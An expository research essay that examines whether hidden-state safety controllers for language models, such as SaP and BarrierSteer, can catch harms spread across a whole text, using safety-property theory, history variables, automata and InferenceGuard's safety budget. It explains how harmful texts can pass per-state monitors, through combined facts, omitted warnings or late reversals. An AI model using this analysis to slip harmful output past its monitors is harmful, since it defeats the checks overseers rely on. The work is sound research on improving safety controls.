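# Harmful text as a property of whole token sequences rather than of individual hidden states

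## Hidden states, generated text and the claim to be judged

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Each piece comes from a long calculation, whose intermediate results, called hidden states, are vectors of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Several research groups have tried to make language models safer by modifying these vectors. They train a classifier to divide the space of hidden states into a safe region and an unsafe one, and while the model is producing text, they push any vector that lands in the unsafe region back into the safe one. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps robots and aircraft within their operating limits.

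In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) present SaP (Safety Polytope), a method that bounds the safe region with flat walls. They write that next-token predictions inside the walls "are therefore safe". That conclusion needs examining, because a text can do harm through the way its parts combine even when each part would be harmless alone, and it is not obvious that a test that takes one vector at a time can detect this.

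### How a language model produces text

The models are transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as a running example.

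At each step, the model's input is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens generated so far. A forward pass is one computation over the prefix that gives the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. It starts by looking up a vector for each token in the prefix (768 numbers in GPT-2-small) and adding a vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2-small) then updates these vectors in turn. Within each layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that position and all earlier ones. It turns these comparisons into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the same positions' value vectors. A small neural network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds the outputs of attention and this network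 to the vector it started from.

A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), a paper on how information survives in language models, draws the computation as a grid with token positions on one axis and layers on the other. GPT-2-small has 12 layers, so a 100-token prefix produces 1,200 hidden states. The model predicts the next token directly from only one of them, the top-layer state at the newest position. It converts that state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

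The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and starts another pass. It repeats this until it draws a special end token, and the prompt and response together make a finished text. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the context before it (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*). The same prompt generally produces different responses on different runs.

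Either axis of the grid, layers or tokens, can be treated as time, and Pakniyat complains that work on controlling language models routinely conflates the two. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats depth as time, so a trajectory runs upwards through the layers. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) stays at one layer, the twentieth in its experiments, and follows the newest token's hidden state from one token to the next. "Every hidden state stayed in the safe set" therefore refers to different vectors in the two papers. The token-by-token reading is the one that bears on the claim, because harm that builds up over a text does so along the tokens.

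### What passes from one token to the next

The tokens carry over from one pass to the next, and with the model's weights fixed, they are enough to recompute every hidden state. Recomputing is slow, so practical systems keep the keys and values of all earlier positions, at all layers, in a key-value cache. Pakniyat proves that using the cache gives exactly the same result. Because no position gives attention weight to later positions, appending a token changes no hidden state at any earlier position. The old cache and the incoming token are therefore enough to compute the next probabilities, and adding the new token's keys and values to the old cache gives the new one. Systems theorists use the word "state" for a quantity like this, which contains everything from the past that is needed to compute what comes next.

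Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the hidden states of all positions at a layer, taken together, determine the next-token probabilities. Keys and values are fixed functions of the hidden states, so a model with standard attention can discard the cache and recompute it, but it still needs the hidden states of earlier positions. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, describe the transformer as a recurrent network that carries a state of unlimited size from step to step. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) distinguishes in its notation between the cache, which serves as memory, and the newest final-layer vector, which is the output of the current step.

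The newest hidden state is only part of the model's state. At the final layer, it determines the probabilities of the next token but not those of the token after that. At layer 20, it does not determine even the next token's probabilities, because the remaining layers also use the keys and values from earlier positions.

Karnik and Bansal (2025) acknowledge in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* that the exact state is the cache. Because the cache grows with every token, they instead use the hidden state of the last emitted token at a single layer, which they call a "partially observable abstraction". They also assume that the model always picks the most likely token, and they write each of these vectors as a function of the previous one. This is exact only if two prefixes with the same latest vector always lead to the same next vector, which the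 architecture does not guarantee.

Tran and colleagues point out that the newest hidden state reflects the query and the earlier response as well as the current token, as one would expect from attention. Experiments are needed to establish how much of the earlier text it encodes, and whether that includes the facts that determine whether the text is harmful.

The model's state is also limited by what its context contains. GPT-2-small takes at most 1,024 tokens, and once a text exceeds that limit, the oldest tokens drop out of the input, though a reader can still read them. A model instance, one run of a model with its own context, receives outside material only as text. In Pakniyat's account, when a model calls a tool such as a database, generation pauses and the result is added to the context as tokens. Two instances working on two halves of a task share no information unless somebody passes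 text between them.

### Rules that test one state at a time

A trace is the sequence of states or tokens that one run goes through. A safe set C is the set of states that a rule allows. A per-state constraint accepts a trace exactly when every state in the trace is in C. Neither the order of the states nor the number of times a state repeats affects the result.

Computer scientists who verify hardware and software call a property an invariant if such a rule captures it in full. A lecture at RWTH Aachen defines an invariant as the set of all traces in which one fixed condition holds at every step. The definition concerns infinite traces, but a finished text fits it if the text's last state repeats forever, which is how Chen and colleagues treat the end token.

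A water tank's level must stay below a painted line. The state is the level, the safe set is every level below the line, and checking the level at every moment detects any violation. A second rule says that nobody may open a certain valve twice, and here the state is the valve's position. The trace closed, open, closed obeys this rule and the trace closed, open, closed, open breaks it, yet both contain the same two states. A safe set that includes both states accepts both traces, and one that leaves out either state rejects both, so no safe set accepts the first trace and rejects the second. The valve rule is therefore not an invariant, but it belongs to the wider class of safety properties, in which every violation can be detected at a definite moment (here, the second opening).

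Even when a rule has several constraints, the states that satisfy all of them still form one set, and the rule still tests each state alone. SaP's polytope, for example, is the region where several linear inequalities all hold, and Tran and colleagues require several learned functions to be non-negative at once.

Whether the latest state is enough to judge the claim depends on how the state is defined. If the valve's state included its whole past, the latest state would be enough. Chen and colleagues define the state of their decision process as the entire token sequence, but they test their inequalities on a vector that the model computes from that sequence at one layer. Whether that vector is enough depends largely on what information is lost in computing it.

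### Who decides that a text is harmful

Nazeri and colleagues define harm as the set of token sequences, up to some maximum length, that should not appear as responses. Because nobody can write out the full set, they specify it with an oracle, a function that takes a token sequence and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. In practice, the oracle may be a list of forbidden tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator. With a list, a response counts as harmful if any of its tokens is on the list, so each token is judged separately. A classifier or moderator can also take into account how the tokens combine.

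Whether an output is harmful also depends on the prompt. "Yes, double the amount" is good advice in reply to a question about flour but may kill someone in reply to a question about medicine. The automated judge in *C-SafeGen* (2026) takes the prompt and output together and returns categories such as "violence" or "safe".

The safe-set methods use training data of the same form. Chen and colleagues start from token sequences labeled safe or unsafe, where the label commonly comes from human annotators or from whether an attack on the model succeeded. To judge a full sentence, they use the hidden state at the end token. Tran and colleagues start from a query, a response and one label for the whole response, given by a human or an automated classifier. Both groups then apply the text's label to hidden states that no one labeled directly.

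Karnik and Bansal score the hidden state z at step t as ℓ(z_t) = 0.5 − c(y₀, …, y_t), where c is the probability a separate text classifier assigns to the text up to that point being offensive. They count the state as a failure when the score is zero or less. Although ℓ is written as a function of one vector, the harm it measures is a property of the whole token sequence so far.

### The claim and the three things it needs

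The claim to be judged is that a run's finished text is harmless if every hidden state at the controlled layer lies in the learned safe set C. This claim needs three premises, each of which can be false even if the other two are true.

One is that the harm can be expressed as a condition on single states. This requires an ideal set, C*, such that a text is harmless whenever all its hidden states lie in C*. The empty set trivially qualifies, because a rule that allows no state allows no harmful text. (The Aachen lecture includes this degenerate case, an invariant whose condition is "false".) So C* must also admit the harmless texts that people want from the model, and the valve fails this requirement.

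Training produces the learned set C from a finite collection of labelled examples, and C must also lie inside C*, at least for the states that actually arise. If it doesn't, the failure is like that of a tank with its limit line painted too high, where the level is the right thing to watch but the limit is wrong.

Finally, the controller must keep the states in C. SaP runs the forward pass up to the chosen layer, searches for the nearest vector that satisfies the inequalities, replaces the original hidden state with the result and completes the pass. The search is approximate and may stop before it satisfies them all. Tran and colleagues compute their corrections from a barrier function, which is non-negative exactly on the safe set, using a simplified local model of how the hidden state changes. Either method could therefore fail to keep the states in C even if C is correctly defined.

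If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows, because states in C are then also in C* and the text is harmless. Fixing one failed premise does not fix another. More labelled examples may improve C, and a better search may improve the control, but neither will produce a C* if none exists.

Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to an idealised model and a classifier's score, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model. Tran and colleagues make their guarantees conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. Meeting that condition is partly a matter of better training, but the condition also assumes that a set of single hidden states can capture the property at all. Where the harm lies in how the parts of a text combine, that assumption needs a separate argument.

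## Testing whether a harm can be caught one state at a time

Whether a set of single states can capture a harm is a mathematical question, and research on program verification provides the tools to answer it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a program's execution as an infinite sequence of states and defines a property as a set of such sequences. For example, "the program never divides by zero" is the set of all sequences in which no division by zero occurs. A property can therefore depend in any way on the order, repetition and combination of states. This definition suits harmful text because a harm can be defined as a set of texts even when no single word makes them harmful.

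### Safety properties and bad prefixes

Every violation of a safety property involves a "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. More exactly, P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning whose continuations are all outside P. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call such a beginning a bad prefix, and a minimal bad prefix if no shorter beginning of it is bad. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every request gets an answer. No finite beginning is enough to establish a violation of a liveness property, because the good thing may still happen.

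Every invariant is a safety property, because the first state outside the safe set completes a bad prefix. But not every safety property is an invariant. In an example from Kupferman and Vardi, the only permitted sequences of zeros and ones are all zeros and all ones. This is a safety property, because any other sequence eventually contains both a 0 and a 1, and after that no continuation can produce a permitted sequence. It is not an invariant, because a per-state constraint that accepts both permitted sequences must allow both 0 and 1, so it also accepts mixed sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on.

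"All zeros" and "all ones" are each invariants, but "all zeros or all ones" is not. Alpern and Schneider point out that the union of two safety properties is always a safety property, but the union of two invariants is not always an invariant.

The valve rule is likewise a safety property but not an invariant. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) gives another example, a cash machine that may pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN.

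### Two facts that are harmful only together

Suppose fact a is the address of a house and fact b is the week its owners are away. A text is harmful if it contains both facts and harmless otherwise. To keep the example small, each fact is a single token and the state is the latest token.

The texts "a, end" and "b, end" are both harmless, so a constraint that accepts them must allow the tokens a, b and end. It then also accepts "a, b, end", because it allows every token in that text.

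The ideal set C* therefore does not exist for this harm. The structure is the same as with the zeros and ones: the harmless texts are those without a together with those without b, and either group alone would be an invariant. (If two model instances write one fact each, there is not even a single harmful text to find.)

### The visited-state test

The same reasoning works for any definition of state. For a text x, let V(x) be the set of states the model visits in producing x. A per-state constraint with safe set C accepts x exactly when every state in V(x) is in C. Let U be the set of states the model visits in producing at least one harmless text.

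**Claim.** Some per-state constraint accepts every harmless text and rejects every harmful one if and only if every harmful text visits a state outside U, the set of states that at least one harmless text visits.

**Proof.** Suppose a constraint with safe set C separates the two kinds of text. It accepts every harmless text, so C contains all of U. It rejects every harmful text, so every harmful text visits a state outside C, and therefore outside U. Conversely, suppose every harmful text visits a state outside U, and let C = U. The constraint accepts every harmless text, because all its states are in U by definition, and rejects every harmful text, because at least one of its states is not.

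The proof also shows that any constraint that accepts all harmless texts has a safe set that contains U. A harmful text whose hidden states all lie in U therefore passes every such constraint.

One harmful text is enough to refute a claim of separability if a set of harmless texts together contains all its states. Two harmless texts were enough in the example. Confirming the claim is much harder, because U depends on all harmless texts and nobody has a list of those. A state that occurs only in the harmful half of a dataset may still occur in a harmless text outside the dataset.

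### When the state is the latest token

If the state is the latest token, a per-state constraint is a list of permitted tokens. Such a list can separate harmful from harmless texts only if every harmful text contains a token that no harmless text contains.

Insults fail this test. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) studied misogynistic comments in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Latin script. They wrote pairs of sentences with the same slur and the same target, such as "She was called [slur]", which they label misogynistic, and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong", which they do not. Their set has 144 sentences with a slur, half of each kind, so a rule that flags every slur is right half the time. They chose that balance, so it does not estimate how often people condemn slurs in real comments. With the slur masked, the best of their simple classifiers,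 which used the surrounding words and characters, labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of pairs, and a frontier language model made no mistakes on the full benchmark. The text contains the information needed to tell the sentences apart, but a filter that only checks each token against a list cannot use it.

Reading the whole text does not guarantee a correct judgement either. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that language models of the time often confused using harmful words with mentioning them, and so flagged people who were arguing against hate speech or misinformation. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

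One solution is to judge each token together with the text before it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor that scores each new token of a response from a vector that also reflects the prompt and earlier tokens. They assume that harmful tokens exist only in harmful responses, and one term of their training objective penalises the monitor for judging a response harmful without finding a harmful token in it. Together, the assumption and the penalty amount to the condition in the visited-state test. The assumption would fail for words taken out of context, because the paper's labels count the ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives of a harmful sentence as harmful. It can hold only if the same word produces different vectors in different contexts.

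Li and colleagues' dataset also suggests that the assumption is weakest for responses whose sentences are harmless individually but harmful together. They had a language model label each sentence, and they kept a harmful response only if at least one of its sentences was labelled harmful. This reduced the number of harmful responses from 14,064 to 12,837. Some of the 1,227 were probably removed because of labelling errors, but the filter would also have removed any response that was harmful only as a whole. The monitor's high scores are therefore weak evidence that it can detect such responses.

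### When the state is the whole prefix

If the state is the whole prefix, a text visits each of its prefixes in order, and its last state is the finished text. No other text visits that state, because nothing follows the end token. Every harmful text therefore visits a state that no harmless text visits, so every harm passes the test. The safe set can contain all prefixes except the finished harmful texts. This safe set is correct but not very useful, because using it means judging the text only once it is complete.

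An unfinished prefix lies outside U exactly when no harmless text begins with it, that is, when it is a bad prefix. A constraint that intervenes at any other unfinished prefix also stops some harmless text. In the two-fact example, "a, b" is a bad prefix. A controller that blocks b after a stops the harm before the text ends and still allows b in texts without a.

The end token also makes harmlessness a safety property, whatever the harm. Following Alpern and Schneider's convention, we assume the end token repeats forever once a text has finished. A harmful finished text can then be followed only by more end tokens, which do not make it harmless. The finished text is therefore a bad prefix, and every violation has one. Alpern and Schneider's list of safety properties includes an older example, partial correctness, which requires that a program not stop with a wrong result, so the bad thing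 is the act of stopping.

This argument depends on two conventions. First, a run that never reaches an end token counts as harmless, so a system that cuts off long responses has to treat the cutoff as an end. Second, the end token has to be final. If a chatbot can correct itself in its next turn, either the first response already counts as harmful or the whole conversation has to be judged as one text.

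We therefore learn almost nothing about how hard a harm is to catch by calling harmlessness a safety property. It is more useful to know how early the first bad prefix comes. Kupferman and Vardi compare detectors that recognise every bad prefix with detectors that recognise at least one in each violating sequence, perhaps some steps late. They consider the second kind nearly as good for finding faults in a design. Late detection matters more when someone is reading the output as it is generated. Li and colleagues describe how a moderator that waits for the complete output either delays the answer or lets the user read the harmful text before withdrawing it.

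### How early different harms show

| Kind of harm | Can a list of permitted tokens separate it? | Where the first bad prefix ends |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden string of one token | Yes | At that token |
| Forbidden string of several tokens | Only if one of them occurs in no harmless text | At the last token of the string |
| Combination of two facts | No | At the second fact |
| Missing warning | No | At the end token |
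| Passage that later text can repair | No | At the end token |

A forbidden string, such as a leaked password, does harm wherever it appears. Even in what looks like the easiest case, no list of individual tokens can identify the password if the model writes it as six separate digits, because all six also occur in harmless texts.

Published moderation rules often mix several of these kinds. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) includes a rule that counts content as unsafe if sensitive expressions in it are "explicit, repeated, severe, or dominant". A single word may be explicit enough to make the content unsafe. Repetition can be detected only at a later occurrence, so it behaves like a combination. Dominance is a proportion, and a violent opening stops being dominant if enough ordinary text follows. Someone enforcing this rule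 one state at a time would have to treat the four adjectives separately.

**Missing warnings.** Let p be a passage that recommends a medicine and needs a warning about side effects. The text "p, end" is harmful and "p, warning, end" is harmless. The harmless text contains every token of the harmful one, and the two share every prefix up to the end of p. The first bad prefix is therefore "p, end" itself. Without an end token, "the warning comes eventually" would be a liveness property. With one, the warning must come before the end token. A controller can enforce this by blocking the end token until the warning appears, so a harm that can only be detected at the last token can sometimes still be prevented.

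Omissions are a large part of the harm in medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate thousands of possible actions in 100 real consultation cases, then scored the recommendations of language models and clinical AI tools against those ratings. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) reports omission rates above error rates in 29 of 30 models. For decisions during the initial work-up of patients, the omission rate was 33.4% and the error rate was 0.3%. Both studies count missing recommendations in general, not just missing warnings.

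It is also harder to agree on which texts are harmful when the harm lies in an omission. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores harm from what an answer says separately from harm by omission. In one scenario, a patient has ten days' supply of the sedative alprazolam left, cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asks how to reduce the dose. All five graded answers from Claude Opus said that stopping abruptly is dangerous and suggested ways to get a new prescription, but none gave a schedule. Any sentence in those answers could appear in a harmless answer. Across the benchmark, one AI evaluator found omission harm in 551 answers, and a second AI judge scored 477 of those answers zero for omission harm. Gringras attributes the disagreement largely to the second judge's rubric for scoring omissions. Researchers have to settle which texts belong to the harmful set before they can test whether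 such a harm is separable.

**Passages that later text makes harmless.** "Mix bleach with ammonia for a stronger cleaner" is dangerous advice. If the text goes on "This tip is all over the internet, and the mixture gives off poisonous gas", it becomes a warning. A harmless text can therefore begin with the first sentence, so that sentence is not a bad prefix. The two Hinglish sentences likewise share their opening words through the slur, and the word for "wrong" comes only afterwards. A later sentence can also reveal that a passage was a quotation or a line from a novel.

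Later text cannot repair every harm. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in the reasoning of language models, has a category called "performative safety" for disclaimers that accompany harmful information without preventing its release. The next sentence can correct a false belief or withdraw an insult, but working instructions remain usable whatever follows, so a bad prefix exists as soon as the instructions are complete. The same applies to the two facts about the house, if they are true. Whether a harm can be repaired therefore depends on how it reaches its victim, and this may differ between two passages with equally alarming wording.

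A text can also start out harmless and become harmful, so a harmless beginning doesn't show that the rest will be harmless. Li and colleagues quote a response that opens by explaining that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide.

Practical monitors often intervene before any bad prefix exists. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "To build a bomb, first you must" as an example. A detector that flags the first explicit violation may let it through. It is not a bad prefix, since the sentence could continue "be out of your mind". The paper's system, StreamGuard, gives it a high score because likely continuations are harmful, so the score estimates the prefix's harm probability.

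Li and colleagues' monitor also reacts early. It detected over 80% of the harmful responses within the first 30% of their tokens, although in the worst case it needed the whole response. Harmful responses in their dataset therefore usually give early signs, but this doesn't establish that bad prefixes came that early, because the dataset contained only one continuation of each partial response. A monitor that stops generation at an early sign will also stop some texts that would have turned out harmless.

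### Constraints that are stricter than necessary

In the appendix to *BarrierSteer*, Tran and colleagues write that a worst-case guarantee would need a safe set C that corresponds exactly to text-level safety. This is arguably stronger than necessary, because C can block all harm by excluding at least one state of every harmful text, even if it also excludes states of harmless texts.

In the two-fact example, a constraint on single tokens that rejects "a, b, end" must ban a, b or end. No text could finish without the end token, so the constraint must ban a or b. Either ban blocks every harmful text, but it also blocks every harmless text that mentions the banned fact. This loss grows with the number of harmful combinations. If there are ten facts and any two of them are harmful together, the constraint can permit only one of the ten, although a text could harmlessly contain any one of them.

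Another way to make a constraint stricter is to add a safety margin, as Singh and colleagues do in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. The margin removes the states closest to the boundary. This helps against a harmful combination of facts a and b only if the removed states include those of a or those of b. There is no reason to expect that, since each fact is harmless alone.

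Banning a common word blocks many innocent uses, unlike banning a leaked password. A list of allowed words that omits "bomb" rejects the question "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives as an example of a harmless prompt with an alarming word. The guardrail model in that paper, which reads the prompt as a whole, wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark designed to provoke such mistakes.

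A moderation system can also block many harmless messages and still miss hateful ones. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 comments through AutoMod, the automatic chat filter of the streaming platform Twitch. The filter blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage, yet on some datasets it let through up to 94% of hateful messages. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that had passed, AutoMod removed all of them. AutoMod uses machine learning and its workings are not public, so it may not be a word list, but it behaved much like one in these experiments. A hateful message without slurs consists of words that harmless messages also use, so a word list strict enough to stop it would have to ban ordinary vocabulary.

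Making a constraint stricter cannot prevent harm caused by silence. The software newsletter Computer Things remarks that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties, which is true of rules that forbid particular actions. A rule against missing warnings forbids stopping too soon, so a system that says nothing breaks it. Wu and colleagues included a "Do Nothing" option in their medical benchmark and found that it could lead to severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst model. An empty answer contains only the end token. A constraint on single tokens can ban every other token without affecting that answer, and if it bans the end token, no answer can finish. The controller must refuse the end token at some moments and allow it at others, so it needs a record of what the text already contains, which a history variable provides.

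## Adding the missing history to the state

To enforce a rule against missing warnings, a controller has to track at every step whether a warning is still needed. It can store this as one bit next to the latest token. The bit turns on when the text recommends a medicine and off when the warning follows. With this bit in the state, the rule is an invariant that forbids the end token while the bit is on, and a program can check it one step at a time.

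Adding history to the state works for every safety property. Whether a prefix is bad depends only on the prefix, so a state that records enough of it can always be used to detect a bad one. This is the strongest reply to the claim that some harms cannot be caught one state at a time. Recording the whole text so far makes the reply true but unhelpful, but it becomes useful if the record can be much smaller than the text and a program can keep the record up to date.

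### History variables

Computer scientists who prove programs correct have used such records since at least the 1970s. In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988), Abadi and Lamport describe a history variable as one that "merely records past actions".

Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, explain the idea with a toy server described in the specification language TLA+. A user sends the server integers one at a time. The server answers "Hi" if the number is the largest so far, "Lo" if it is the smallest, "Both" if it is both and "None" if it is neither. One specification stores every number received. Another stores only the smallest and the largest, which is enough to give the same answers but not to reconstruct the full set. To relate the two, Lamport and Merz add a variable h to the second specification. h starts as the empty set, and each number is added to it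 when the server responds, so h always equals the set of numbers received so far.

Their theorem gives conditions under which a system with h added behaves exactly as it did without h. The starting value of h must come from the system's starting state. Each step then sets the new h by a formula that may use the old h and the system's state before and after the step. h must not influence any other variable.

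Lamport and Merz also mention that the requirement that one kind of action happen before another becomes an invariant once a history variable records which actions have occurred. For the cash machine that may pay out only after a correct PIN, the history variable needs only one bit, and the invariant is that the machine never pays while the bit is off.

Abadi and Lamport also add a prophecy variable, which predicts what the system will do later. Recognizing a bad prefix does not require one, because everything that makes the prefix bad is already in it.

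In a proof, h is only a device for reasoning, and Lamport and Merz point out that nobody has to build it into the hardware or software. A language-model controller, however, must compute h while the model is writing and use it to change what the model writes, so a mistake in h becomes a mistake in the output.

### Pairing a system with an automaton

The theorem on history variables does not specify what to record, but for many properties a standard construction does. It uses a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and changes state according to a fixed table. The automaton recognises a sequence if it finishes reading it in one of the states designated as accepting. A safety property is regular if some finite automaton recognises exactly its bad prefixes. Every invariant is regular, but Kfoury (2018) notes in *Regular Safety Properties*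 that some safety properties are not.

*Model Checking Regular Safety Properties* (Katoen, 2007) combines the system and the automaton into one larger system. Each of its states is a pair ⟨s, q⟩, where s is a state of the original system and q is a state of the automaton. When the system moves from s to t, the automaton reads the label of t and moves from q to its next state. The original system has the safety property exactly when the combined system never reaches a pair with an accepting q. This condition applies to single states of the combined system, so checking the safety property reduces to checking an invariant.

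Katoen (2019), in *Verifying Regular Properties*, gives an example of a regular safety property that is not an invariant: a yellow light must come immediately before every red one. Whether a red light breaks this rule depends on the light before it. An automaton for the rule needs three states: the last light was yellow, the last light was some other colour, or a red light has appeared without a yellow one immediately before it. The third is the accepting state. In the 2007 lecture, Katoen applies the construction to an ordinary traffic light. The combined system reaches only four pairs of light and automaton states, none of which contains the accepting state, so the light obeys the rule.

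The time and memory for such a check grow with the size of the system multiplied by the size of the automaton, which rules out checking a language model exhaustively. GPT-2-small, with 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, has about 10^4,814 possible full-length sequences. We also know the result in advance. The model gives every token some probability, however small, so without a controller it can produce every harmful text.

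The automaton itself carries over to language models, where a controller can run it alongside the model and reject any token that would move the automaton into an accepting state. For this use, the automaton must be deterministic, with exactly one next state for each symbol, so that the controller can determine the current value of its record. Katoen's construction also allows automata with several possible next states. He notes that every such automaton has a deterministic equivalent, although the conversion can make it exponentially larger.

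### The two facts with a record

In the house example, fact a is the address, fact b is the week the owners are away, and a text is harmful if it contains both. Let the record h be the set of these facts that have appeared so far. It has four possible values: neither fact, only a, only b, or both. It starts with whichever facts the prompt contains. When the latest token is a or b, the controller adds that fact to h; otherwise h stays the same. The constraint forbids only the value "both".

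With an empty prompt, the text "a, end" moves the record to "only a", where it stays, and "b, end" moves it to "only b". The text "a, b, end" moves it to "only a" and then to "both", and the controller can refuse b at that second step. Every harmful text now visits a state that no harmless text visits, so the harm passes the visited-state test.

The record also lets the controller avoid a stricter constraint that would block harmless texts. When any two of ten facts are harmful together, the controller can allow any one of them in each text and block only a second, instead of banning nine of them from every text.

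### How much memory a harm demands

Two prefixes may leave the record at the same value only if the same continuations make them harmful. Suppose prefixes u and v leave the record at the same value, and the controller updates the record using only its current value and the next token. Any continuation w then takes the record through the same values after u as after v, so the controller gives both finished texts the same verdict. If only one of the texts is harmful, one of the verdicts is wrong.

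We call two prefixes equivalent if exactly the same continuations make them harmful. The smallest correct record has one value for each class of equivalent prefixes. The classes themselves can serve as the values because adding the same token to two equivalent prefixes leaves them equivalent, so the current class and the next token determine the next class. This result is known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem. It is closely related to a fact in Katoen's lectures, that every regular set of sequences has a unique smallest deterministic automaton.

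Suppose now that there are ten fragments and a text is harmful if it contains any three of them. We count only prefixes that have not yet reached the end token. A prefix may contain none of the fragments (1 case), one (10 cases), two (45 cases), or three or more (1 case, because the text is then already harmful). That makes 1 + 10 + 45 + 1 = 57 values, which fit into 6 bits.

Each of these cases needs a different value. If two prefixes contain different numbers of fragments, both below three, a continuation with just enough new fragments completes the harm only for the prefix that has more. If they contain equally many but different fragments, a continuation that includes a fragment only the second prefix has can complete the harm for the first but not the second. For example, if the first prefix has fragments 1 and 2 and the second has fragments 1 and 3, adding fragment 3 brings the first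 to three different fragments and leaves the second at two.

A plain counter is not enough, because a text may repeat a fragment. A controller that stores only a count of two fragments cannot distinguish a repeat of one of them from a third fragment.

| Harm | Fewest values of the record | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 facts | 4 | 2 |
| Any 2 of 10 fragments | 12 | 4 |
| Any 3 of 10 fragments | 57 | 6 |
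| Any 5 of 10 fragments | 387 | 9 |
| All of 10 fragments | 1,024 | 10 |

When a harm needs all n of its fragments, the record must distinguish every subset of them, because each subset leaves different fragments missing. There are 2^n subsets, but the record needs only n bits, one for each fragment, so even a harm with a thousand fragments would need only a thousand bits.

No finite automaton recognises the bad prefixes of a property with infinitely many classes. In Katoen's example, the number of drinks a vending machine has dispensed must never exceed the number of coins inserted. A fourth drink breaks the rule after three coins but not after four. Any two different numbers of coins can be told apart this way, so a history variable needs a separate value for each number. *Regular properties* (Srivathsan, 2015) gives a similar rule that compares how often two events have occurred. A history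 variable can still handle these rules because it may be a whole number of any size. If texts have at most 1,024 tokens and each token is at most one coin or one drink, the number fits into 11 bits.

### A record of the remaining safety budget

At least one method for language models explicitly adds a history variable. In *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) present InferenceGuard, which steers a model during generation without changing its weights. Each token has a safety cost, each response has a total budget d, and the added variable is the remaining budget.

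The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards and costs. *Saute RL* (2022) introduced an algorithm that adds the remaining budget to the state so that the program satisfies its safety constraint with probability one, rather than only on average. An average constraint is much weaker because it allows some runs to far exceed the budget as long as others stay well below it. *Saute RL* also warns that a constraint with probability one can be too restrictive for some applications.

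Write r_t for the remaining budget at step t and c_t for the safety cost of the token at that step. InferenceGuard updates the budget by

r_{t+1} = (r_t − c_t) / γ, with r_0 = d.

The discount factor γ, which is 0.999 in the experiments, makes later costs count slightly less than earlier ones. Dividing the remaining budget by γ keeps it on the same scale as the costs still to come. Without a discount (γ = 1), a budget of 10 and costs of 3, 4 and 5 leave 7, then 3, then −2. The remaining budget, r_t, must stay above zero. This constraint applies to each enlarged state, but it limits a sum over the whole response.

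To enforce the rule, Ji and colleagues make the task cost, which measures how poorly a response serves the user, infinite whenever the remaining budget is zero or less. Their main theorem concerns the policy, or method of choosing tokens, that minimizes the expected task cost after this change. If that minimum is finite, the policy stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive probability of using up the budget would make the expected cost infinite.

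The theorem thus assumes that some policy never exceeds the safety budget. Ji and colleagues also assume that safety costs are never negative, so a spent budget cannot recover. For the version that works on the model's internal state, they assume that this state determines the same costs and next steps as the text itself. Their critic, a small network that predicts how a partial response will turn out, receives the key-value cache as well as the newest hidden states, which makes this assumption more plausible than it would be for a single vector. The critic also receives the remaining budget as a number, so it does not have to infer it from activations. The theorem also requires technical conditions, such as bounded costs and a form of continuity.

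The theorem describes the best possible policy, which InferenceGuard can only approximate by searching. It samples many candidate continuations of 32 tokens each, heavily penalizes those that exceed the budget or that the critic expects to exceed it, and keeps the best quarter. If no candidate is acceptable, it samples again while avoiding the tokens of the failed candidates. After the last permitted attempt, it continues with whatever candidates it has.

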